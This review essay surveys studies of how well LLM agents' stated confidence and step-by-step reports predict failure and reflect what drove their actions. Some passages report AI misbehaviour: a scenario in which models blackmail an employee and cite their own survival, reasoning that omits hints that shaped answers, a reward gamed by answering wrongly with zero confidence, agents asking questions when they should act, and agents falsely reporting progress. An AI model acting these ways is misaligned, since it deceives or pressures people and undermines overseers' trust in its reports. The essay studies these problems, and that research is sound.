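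The ECE also depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its success rate. On that assumption, GPT-5.1's figures imply an average final confidence of about 80% with the report deleted and 67% with it kept. Its success rate was also 10 points higher with the report kept, which accounts for over two fifths of the improvement in ECE. GPT-OSS-120B completed only 8% of its purchases with the report kept, but its average confidence was about 85%. A model that fails this often can be well calibrated only if its confidence is usually low.

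The two papers also use different standards. Zhang and colleagues compare their methods with other agents, while Matsnev compares each agent with perfect calibration, so an agent can improve by the first standard and still do badly by the second. Reconsidering can also undo some of the improvement. In ALFWorld, the ECE of the last score was 0.109 when the agent only kept its reports and 0.174 in the full system, as one would expect if reconsidering raises confidence in wrong plans.

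### Comparisons with no report at all

Neither study clearly shows the effect of asking for reports, because neither has an agent that demonstrably wrote none. All three of Matsnev's setups ask for the full report. Zhang and colleagues describe ReAct as acting without evaluating itself, but they give calibration results for it, including the average and lowest confidence in each run, so it must have been asked for a score at every step. Matsnev credits Zhang and colleagues with the setup that requests a report and then deletes it, which suggests that their ReAct agent also wrote reports.

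*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison, although its subject is different. It describes a system that hides an identifying code in an agent's choices so that the agent's owner can later prove where they came from. At each step, the system asks the agent for a list of possible actions with a probability for each, and a program then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Huang and colleagues compared agents that gave probabilities, but had no hidden code, with ordinary ReAct agents that gave no probabilities. Both used DeepSeek-Chat and ran every task three times.

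| Tasks | No probabilities | Probabilities for possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard test | 83.1% | 89.5% |
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| ToolBench (using online services) | 59.6% | 59.9% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the request made the agent compare its options more carefully. This is the best evidence here that listing alternatives before acting can help, but the agents also chose actions differently. The ordinary agent always took its most likely action, while the other agent's action came from a random draw. The published prompt that asks for probabilities also includes solved examples and step-by-step instructions for each type of household task, such as finding an object, heating it in the microwave and taking it to its destination. The comparison is fair only if the ordinary agent had the same help. The request also doesn't ask for reasons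 or concerns, so the experiment tests only part of the full report.

An agent can also consider several possibilities about its surroundings, rather than several actions. *Grounded in Imagination* (2026) describes a household planner that keeps several possible answers to a question, such as where an object might be, and gives each a probability. It completed 51 of 60 searches for objects, compared with 47 when it kept only one answer. On 120 tasks in which the surroundings changed, it completed 110 with several answers and 109 with one. When the planner ranked its answers without giving probabilities, it again found 47 of the 60 objects, so the ranked list alone brought no measurable benefit. A difference of four searches could be chance, but the design is sensible because an agent that rates the cabinet as the most likely place for a bowl and the drawer as the next most likely can try the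 drawer if the bowl isn't in the cabinet.

### Reconsidering or starting again

Li and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' method on newer open-weight models and much longer tasks, in which agents search the web to answer obscure questions. They compared it with a method called BrowseConf, which responds to low confidence only after the agent has finished. If the final confidence score is below 0.9, the agent starts over and learns that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts in total.

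For a similar number of steps, the agent got more answers right by starting over than by reconsidering partway through. This held for both models in the comparison and all three sets of questions. Accuracy also kept rising as the agent made more attempts.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents search. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, and the average run had 8.5. Low confidence in the middle of a run often concerned an idea that the agent was about to drop anyway, so making it reconsider used up steps without adding much. Confidence at the end of a run concerned the answer the agent had settled on.

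This finding may not extend to ALFWorld, where runs are shorter and an agent can waste most of its steps after one early mistake. Like the experiments by Matsnev and by Zhang and colleagues, it also concerns models older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

An agent that has only read web pages can easily start again. A coding agent may have changed files that the harness must first restore, and a shopping agent can't start again once it has paid. In the card holder example, the harness would have to treat "Buy Now" as the end of the attempt, check the agent's confidence before executing the click, and send the agent back to the search page if it was too low.

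## Whether stated uncertainty predicts failure

Holding back doubtful actions or restarting doubtful runs only works if agents report lower confidence when they are about to fail.

### Estimates before, during and after coding tasks

Kaddour and colleagues measured this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark in which an agent changes an average of 107 lines across four files in an existing code base. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before and after each attempt. Before the attempt, it could read the code base and its history but couldn't run or change anything. Afterwards, it also saw the coding agent's changes (the patch).

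Agents that reviewed finished patches were far too optimistic. The average estimated chance of success was 73% for GPT, 61% for Claude and 77% for Gemini, which had succeeded only 22% of the time. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3. The table gives the AUROC, then the ECE.

| When and how the agent estimated | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
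|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| After, asked if the patch was correct | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.37 |
| After, told to look for bugs | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.24 |

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews afterwards, although the reviewers had more information. With only 100 tasks, the differences could easily be chance. Claude's AUROC, for example, has a 95% interval of 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Gemini's early estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

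Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent gave itself a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was not knowing the exact name the browser engine used for the setting. The reviewing agent saw the patch, thought the logic seemed sound and gave it an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

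The agents' estimates fell as they worked. Between a quarter and three quarters of the way through, Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17% and GPT's from 67% to 47%. But the estimates fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's fell slightly more in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed runs.

These late estimates show that the ECE can be misleading. At the three-quarter mark it was 0.19 for GPT and 0.21 for Claude, better than with the bug-finding prompt, which the paper describes as the best calibrated. But the AUROC was only 0.53 for GPT and 0.52 for Claude, so the estimates were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures.

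An agent might also be especially lenient with its own model's work. In a small test with 25 patches per comparison, GPT rated its own patches at 74% and Gemini's at 51%, while Gemini rated GPT's at 91% and its own at 72%. Kaddour and colleagues read GPT's ratings as favouritism, but GPT solved more tasks overall, so both models may have rated its patches higher because they were better.

### How to word the request

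Under the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer's job was to find problems, such as cases the patch didn't handle. Another patch that failed was a one-line addition to the book catalogue OpenLibrary. The ordinary reviewer considered it sensible and gave it 85%. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the new field through the code, found that a later function would leave it out of the output, and gave the patch 25%.

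A prompt like this can improve an overconfident model's calibration by lowering all its estimates equally. If it lowers the estimates for bad patches more, it also improves their ranking. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so the prompt only lowered their average. A statistical correction fitted to GPT's ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's by 16 and 8. These gaps between failures and successes are encouraging, but neither is statistically significant.

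The results suggest asking an agent "what could make this fail?" before asking it for a numerical estimate. Similarly, Koriat and colleagues found that giving a reason against one's answer helped more than giving a reason for it. The results also suggest asking for an estimate before there is a solution, and keeping that estimate. It is less clear how to combine it with a later one. For GPT, taking the lower of the two estimates gave an ECE of 0.32, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary review alone, but taking the higher gave the better AUROC, 0.68.

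The wording may not account for all of the gain, because the bug-finding reviewers also took more steps (23.4 per task instead of 12.7) and cost more ($0.52 instead of $0.23). An agent that adds a sentence about possible bugs to each action, without looking for any, may gain much less.

### Stated confidence against the step number

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) classifies 120 papers by the source of the uncertainty, the method of estimating it and the stage of the agent's work. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments in which agents stated, at every step, their confidence in the current action and the chance that the whole run would succeed. Matsnev and Hathidara had already found that an agent can seem to know its chance of success when its estimate only reflects the length of the run. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the stated chance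 of success with a predictor based only on the number of steps taken. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Task and model | Stated chance of success | Step number only |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.77 |

On HotpotQA, where most runs took three steps, the step number was a weak predictor of failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated chance of success separated successful runs from failed ones better than the step number did on the same questions. However, the model was overconfident at every step, by about 24 percentage points early in a run and 61 points late, though the late figure comes from only 13 steps.

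Llama's AUROC of 0.29 means that it tended to be more confident when it failed. Its average stated chance of success rose from around 60% in the first ten steps to above 80% in the last ten of the 50 it could take. Runs that last that long mostly fail, which may explain the low AUROC.

The agents' confidence in individual actions, by contrast, was 11 to 31 points lower than the share of steps that were correct. A step counted as correct if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. Asking only for "confidence" could therefore produce a number that is too low or far too high, depending on which question the model answers.

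Stated confidence in the action also did little to predict the first mistake. On average, Qwen made its first mistake about a third of the way through the run, with a stated confidence of 0.86. Llama made its first mistake about a fifth of the way through, with a confidence of 0.84, which was about its usual level. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent returned to its state before the error, but at most one in ten succeeded, because recovering used up the remaining steps.

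Lin and colleagues then adjusted Llama's stated chances to match past results. This brought the ECE almost to zero but left the AUROC at 0.50, because the adjustment gave nearly every step the same value, about 11%.

### What other signals cost

A developer can also run the task several times instead of relying on what the agent says about itself. If the runs disagree, at least some of them are probably wrong. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared this method with self-assessment and with the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (pieces of text) in its actions. They tested five models on four sets of tasks, including simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company.

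One of their measures compares the kinds of action in the original run, S, with those in each repeat, Sⱼ:

agreement = average of (kinds of action in both S and Sⱼ ÷ kinds of action in either)

Suppose the shopping agent searched, opened a page and bought a card holder. One repeat run does the same, a second also reads the reviews, and a third searches and then asks the customer a question. The agreement scores are 1, 3/4 and 1/4, which average 0.67.

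| Signal | Extra work per task | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model assesses its finished run | One call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between actions | Three more runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between final messages | Three more runs and a small comparison model | 0.60 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | Three more runs and three calls | 0.69 |

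These averages use the best-scoring version of each signal for each model and set of tasks, chosen after the results were known. This favors the signals with the most versions. There were four ways to compare actions but only two kinds of self-assessment, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.69 does not justify three more runs. Token probabilities did poorly even with at least a dozen versions.

No signal predicted failure well across all models and tasks. On the airline tasks, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.70 depending on the model, while agreement between the outcomes of runs reached 0.87 for one model. But on the telecom tasks, agreement had an AUROC of 0.34 for GPT-4o mini. The model solved only 11% of these tasks, so most of its runs agreed because they had failed.

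Sampling takes more computation if an agent has to do it during a run. Lin and colleagues point out that taking k samples at each of T steps needs about k × T generations. Three samples at each of 50 steps would therefore need about 150. Repeating whole runs may be impossible outside a simulation, since each repeat could order another card holder.

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) describes a way to predict whether a coding task will succeed without asking the agent or repeating any of its work. The method averages the model's internal activity at the end of each action and trains a simple classifier on the result. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't offer, whereas any developer can ask an agent to state its confidence as a number.

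### How tools shift confidence

An agent's actions before it states its confidence also matter. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen2.5-3B factual questions with a search tool and maths problems with a tool for running code. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

| Questions | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained to use it |
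|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

With search, the model was right more often but also more confident when it was wrong. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search engine returns pages whether or not they contain the answer. A store search that returns forty black leather card holders might raise an agent's confidence even if none of the product pages lists how many cards the holder fits.

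The experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject, because the model never used code on factual questions or search on maths. Prompting it to use code also cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, so it may have been less confident because it performed poorly with the tool. It was still at least 87% confident in wrong answers with either tool. The explanation is plausible, but results from a 3-billion-parameter model are weak evidence of how current agents behave.

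### What training adds

Prompting can only draw on whatever link between confidence and success the model already has. Training can strengthen it. Hathidara rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for stating a confidence c close to the outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If an agent states a chance of success c and the true chance is p, its average reward is 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², which is highest when c = p. An agent with a 20% chance of success receives an average reward of 0.84 if it states 0.2 and 0.35 if it states 0.9.

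On recorded runs, training raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 on WebShop. Only the WebShop result beat the predictor based on step number and output length. After Hathidara controlled for those two features, the trained scores still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so the agent had learned something beyond them.

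In live ALFWorld runs, four versions of the training cut expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 and left task success at about 20%. Much of this reduction came from lower confidence overall. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs. That share is lower than the task success rate because failed runs have more steps. The training also made a smaller but useful improvement in how well confidence ranked steps. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

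Training mainly improved the agent's ability to recognise which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared several attempts at the same ALFWorld task, training had not detectably improved how well the agent's confidence distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. It did help in the first three steps of TextWorld runs. Such training may therefore be more useful for deciding which tasks to give an agent than for noticing that a particular attempt has gone wrong.

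A badly designed reward can also make the agent worse at its task. Xuan and colleagues first gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted the squared error in the agent's stated confidence. This reward doesn't penalize a wrong answer given with zero confidence, so an agent can avoid every penalty by answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. On Natural Questions, it reduced Qwen2.5-3B's ECE from 0.53 to 0.09, but accuracy fell from 43% to 22%. They then changed the reward so that every correct answer earned more than any wrong one. Accuracy rose to 46%, ECE was 0.30, and AUROC was 0.70, up from 0.60 before calibration training.

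Researchers can also train a separate model to predict an agent's success, without changing the agent. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) calculated 48 features of each run, such as how token probabilities changed from step to step, and combined them in a simple weighted formula. The table compares the results with stated confidence.

| Questions | ECE, stated | ECE, trained formula | AUROC, stated | AUROC, trained formula |
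|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) improved far more than the ranking, especially on the hardest questions. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern on HotpotQA. A correction fitted to only 25 past runs with known outcomes usually made stated confidence better calibrated, but using more runs didn't make it better at separating successes from failures.

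### Recognising uncertainty and acting on it

An agent can identify exactly what information is missing and still respond badly. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* with problems such as choosing an apartment for a group whose preferences are partly unknown. The agent should act whenever at least one choice would be acceptable under all the preferences the group might still have.

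Suppose the customer hasn't said whether a coin pocket matters more than price. The agent should ask only if the answer would change its choice, so if the $39 card holder is best either way, it should buy it without asking. If no holder meets the budget, learning more about the customer's tastes won't help, and the agent should propose changing the budget.

Half of the 4,320 problems called for action and half for a question or a proposed change. GPT-6 Astra made the wrong decision on 303 of the problems that called for action (14%) and 18 of the others (0.8%). Claude Sonnet 5 made the wrong decision on 468 and 83, respectively. Both models were good at recognizing when to ask a question or propose a change, but they were too ready to do so when they should have acted.

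Changing what the answer had to contain reduced these errors. The original prompts left parts of the required answer vague. A second version specified every field, and a third also asked for evidence, such as the best choice under each possible preference. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on 2,160 of the problems.

| Model | Original prompt | Fields specified | Evidence also required |
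|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 94.6 | 97.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.7 | 90.6 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.1 | 95.8 | 97.0 |

In a separate comparison, reminding the models that they could intervene added little once the fields were clear. The experiment is good evidence, from recent models, that requesting supporting content can improve a decision. But the evidence request was for the exact comparison that settles the problem, which is much more specific than asking an agent what concerns it has. The shopping agent's instruction could be made more specific in a similar way by replacing "what information might be missing?" with "would the missing information change which product you buy?" The experiment used puzzles with exact solutions and no tools, so the gain may be smaller in a real store.

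### Whether the named concern causes the failure

A reviewer can tell where to look from "the page doesn't give a capacity", but not from a confidence of 0.7. The written concerns and the number can also conflict. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a reviewer told to look for bugs mentioned minor concerns, decided that they "don't affect the main use case" and gave 85% to a patch that failed. The cause of the failure isn't given in the paper, so someone who read the concerns might have caught the problem or might have wasted an hour on minor issues. There is also no confirmation in the paper that the setting's name was the problem in the qutebrowser patch.

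As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested whether the concern an agent names is the one that later causes its run to fail. Lin and colleagues list identifying the source of uncertainty as an open problem. The closest work on question answering is *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), in which a second model reads several answers to the same question and uses their disagreements to judge whether the question is unclear or the first model lacks some knowledge. The second model could identify important missing facts, but it was diagnosing another model's answers rather than reporting its own uncertainty during a task.

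*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents' reports more directly. Eight models that process images and text worked in simulated homes and had to state which parts of the task they had completed and whether the last action had helped. The researchers secretly made some actions fail and undid some earlier progress, then checked the models' statements against the simulator. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed setbacks, although their confidence still helped somewhat to distinguish right judgements from wrong ones. The study tests whether agents describe the present correctly, which they must do before anyone can rely on their account of what might go wrong next.

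To test the concerns an agent names, researchers would need to establish the cause of each failure without relying on the agent's report. The simplest way is to introduce the cause themselves. They could leave the capacity off one version of the card holder's page and the colour off another, then check whether the agent's concerns change to match. If the agent names colour as a concern in both versions, it is repeating a stock concern.

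To study failures they did not plant, researchers could restart the run several times from the step where the agent voiced its concern, each time supplying the missing fact it asked about. They would do the same with an unrelated fact. If more runs succeed with the missing fact than with the unrelated one, the agent's concern was relevant to the failure.

Some concerns will match the cause of a failure by luck, particularly if the agent lists many. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by comparing the concerns from each failed run with the causes of other failures. If the agent names the actual cause in 40 of 100 failed runs, and its concerns would match the cause of another randomly chosen failure in 30, chance would explain most of the matches. The test should also include successful runs, to show whether the agent raises the same concerns less often when nothing goes wrong.

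## Whether the report describes what produced the action

To test whether a report is faithful, researchers change the situation the agent faces, change the reasoning it has written, or examine the activity inside the model. Most of these tests concern reasoning traces or explanations of single answers. Few use reports that an agent writes at every step, so the results apply only partly to them.

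### Changing what the report names or leaves out

Suppose the shopping agent picks the $34 card holder from the search results and says it did so because of the price. A tester can repeat that step 100 times with the original page, 100 times with both products at the same price, and 100 times with the products in reverse order. The results here are invented:

| Search results | Runs that pick the same product |
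|---|---|
| Original | 85 |
| Both products cost $39 | 82 |
| Products in reverse order | 30 |

The price hardly matters, although the agent named it. The order matters a great deal, and the agent left it out.

The test can also miss real causes. If a low price and first place would each have been enough to produce the choice, changing either one alone has no effect, and both look irrelevant. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, that the same prompt can produce different answers, and that an unnatural edit can provoke a refusal. A tester therefore needs to repeat the runs and compare the results with those from an edit that shouldn't matter, such as a different order number in the page footer.

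In the best-known early test, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. Models followed the hints without mentioning them in their reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models trained to reason before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Foxxe Labs' *Cross-Industry AI Safety Coalition Warns of Shrinking Window for AI Reasoning Oversight*. Such results show that an account is incomplete, but not that the reasons given are false. The method also works only when a model follows the hint, which newer models do less often.

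Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. An investigating agent found odd behaviour in a model's ordinary replies, edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour recurred. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The original names had misled the model, because the function didn't use those parameters as a maximum and a minimum. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, so a developer could check some of an agent's stated reasons in the same way, if the step can be repeated without consequences.

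### Using explanations to predict other answers

If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removes, on balance:

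gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or a third. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%, depending on the model. This is the best evidence that explanations contain information about how models decide. Random variation in the models' answers limits the gain that any explanation could achieve, but for Qwen3-32B the limit was about 78%, well above the actual gain of 36%.

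The gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had also found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, which Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

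An explanation can also help with prediction without any insight into the decision. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better for every family, but not by much:

| Model family | Gain from own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
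| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |

An outsider who knew only the question and the answer could thus supply about nine tenths of the benefit. Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to the model's knowledge of itself, which may only be knowledge of its general tendencies. A model that generally gives cholesterol a lot of weight will probably mention cholesterol in its explanations, even if it has no access to how it reached its answer in a particular case.

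Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned to predict itself and the other, and neither was better at predicting itself. In related experiments, training made Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B better at judging whether a hint had changed their answers, even though the training data contained no hints of that kind. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did by reading the same conversations. The researchers also trained models to write free-text explanations. On new cases, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described effects that often didn't occur. Training agents to write better reports could lead to the same problem, since reports are also free text.

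### Editing the reasoning

If an action depends on the reasoning before it, changing the reasoning should change the action. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested this by cutting reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or replacing it with filler, then checking whether the answer changed. Models sometimes gave the same answer, which suggests that they hadn't needed the written reasoning.

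*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) applied such tests to agents that had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. Sometimes a message announced that a file's lock status had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B did not reason, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with about 2% when it reasoned.

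The content of the reasoning, rather than its length, reduced rule-breaking. On one set of saved decisions, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 49% of attempts without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. With filler of the same length, the rate was 47%. An accurate table showing which files were locked reduced the rate only to 32%, so the agent often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

Mouseli and Moayedi then made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and swapped the reasoning between them. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file with the original reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. That was almost as often as it moved the unlocked file (45). Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, though swapping the reasoning had little effect on it in a harder version of the test, where the lock had changed since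 the start.

However, when the researchers edited only the sentences that said whether the file was locked, the action changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan at the end of its reasoning rather than the fact given as the reason for that plan. So an action can depend on the agent's reasoning as a whole even though one sentence in it, such as "the file is unlocked", has little effect at that point.

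In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied a scenario in which a model sometimes blackmails an employee whose affair it has discovered. The model's reasoning often includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which look like the motive. The researchers removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Models often repeat a removed idea later, so the researchers also looked at continuations in which it never came back. In all four models, removing the statements about survival hardly changed how often blackmail followed, while removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

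Sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, had little effect on the final decision when they were handwritten or copied from other reasoning. Sentences with the same meaning that the model produced at that point had much more effect, and some eliminated blackmail altogether. An inserted mistake that doesn't change the outcome is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning had no effect on it, because the model may have detected that the sentence didn't belong and disregarded it.

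This result can be reconciled with the experiments by Mouseli and Moayedi and by Okcu and colleagues, in which models readily followed reasoning from elsewhere. Those researchers supplied a whole piece of reasoning and had the model act on it at once, whereas Macar and colleagues inserted a sentence and let the model go on reasoning, which gave it a chance to correct the change.

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer and still leave out what shaped the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B had written after seeing a hint, which the reasoning never mentioned. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by longer and longer portions of that reasoning. The more of it the model saw, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The hint had slightly biased many small decisions in the reasoning, including whether to reconsider,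 and the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Because no single sentence was responsible for the effect, a reader who checked each one might find nothing wrong.

Some mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its action are visible in the text itself. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) used poker, where a program could calculate the correct action for every decision. This made it possible to check separately whether the agent's conclusion followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched its conclusion. About a third of Claude Haiku's interpretable errors came from misapplying a rule it had just stated, with inputs it had estimated correctly. Its misapplications were too cautious 99.5% of the time. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. The shopping agent would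 make a similar mistake if it wrote that it should buy only a holder with a confirmed capacity, noted that the capacity was unconfirmed, and then clicked "Buy Now". A program could catch that mistake without access to the model's internals.

### Comparing the report with internal activity

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's decision from these activations. If the probe succeeds before the model has written any reasoning, the model may already have made the decision. Cox and colleagues could often predict answers this way.

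*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) used probes on Qwen3-8B, which had to decide at each point in a group conversation whether to speak or stay silent. There were five possible reasons to speak, such as correcting a fact or defining a concept, and the researchers knew which one applied in each conversation. Another model read the reasoning and recorded which reason Qwen had stated.

Before training, the stated reason agreed with the correct one at a rate of 0.378. It rose to 0.425 when the researchers rewarded correct decisions, and to 0.474 when they also rewarded decisions that depended on the model's own reasoning. The model got better at giving the correct reason, but that reason may not be what produced its decision. Results varied more between repeated training runs than between the two kinds of reward, so the second increase may be due to chance.

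The probes suggest that the model made its decision while reasoning. Before any reasoning, a probe's AUROC for predicting whether the model would speak was 0.66, hardly better than the 0.63 of a classifier that saw only the conversation. After the reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. For a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning, it was already 0.997 before the model wrote anything.

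The stated reason also seems to have formed during the reasoning. Before the reasoning began, the model's activations showed little sign of that reason. By the end, they matched it more closely than they matched the correct reason. But by then the model had processed its own explanation, so the probe may have detected only the explanation's content. Mendi and Bent raise this objection themselves, and it applies to any probe used after a report. A probe used before the report avoids the problem, but if it finds nothing, the reason may not exist yet or the probe may be too weak to find it.

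A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use, so researchers have to change the activations and see whether the action changes. Okcu and colleagues edited activations during an agent's reasoning and gained only limited control over its actions. Mouseli and Moayedi replaced activations from one history with those from another. They found that an agent's answer to "is this file locked?" depended mostly on activations at the question's words, whereas its action depended more on activations from the earlier history. Asking an agent what it knows may therefore reveal little about the basis for its action.

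Karvonen and colleagues tried three more elaborate tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. None helped Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits would change a model's behaviour any better than it could from the conversation alone. The tools often picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but one tool's output identified the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where it was. Activations are useful for checking when a decision forms, but they can't yet provide a correct list of reasons to compare with an agent's report.

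### Reports about internal states

When an agent reports "I'm uncertain", it makes a claim about its own state. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such claims stay the same when only the wording around the agent changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every submission for a new reason. With each tool call, they had to describe their current state in a few words and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7, a request similar in form to asking for a report at every step.

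In some runs, the models also had a tool described as resetting their processing state and relieving "strain". The tool did not change the task, but after using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. In one run, Claude went from "frustrated", with a rating of 5, to "cautiously optimistic", with a rating of 3. A neutrally worded tool for checking the system's status had a smaller effect on all four models, and none on Claude. The description alone was enough to lower the ratings, which fell by 1.29 points when the tool's response was neutral.

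The lower ratings in the main result could be a reasonable inference, because the models had to rate their processing state and the tool claimed to reset exactly that. Szeider also allows that the words might really change some internal state, which the models then report correctly. These explanations fit less well with a further version of the experiment, in which the models were instructed to base their ratings only on whether their submissions were succeeding and to ignore any language about strain. The effect persisted in two of the four models, although no submission ever succeeded.

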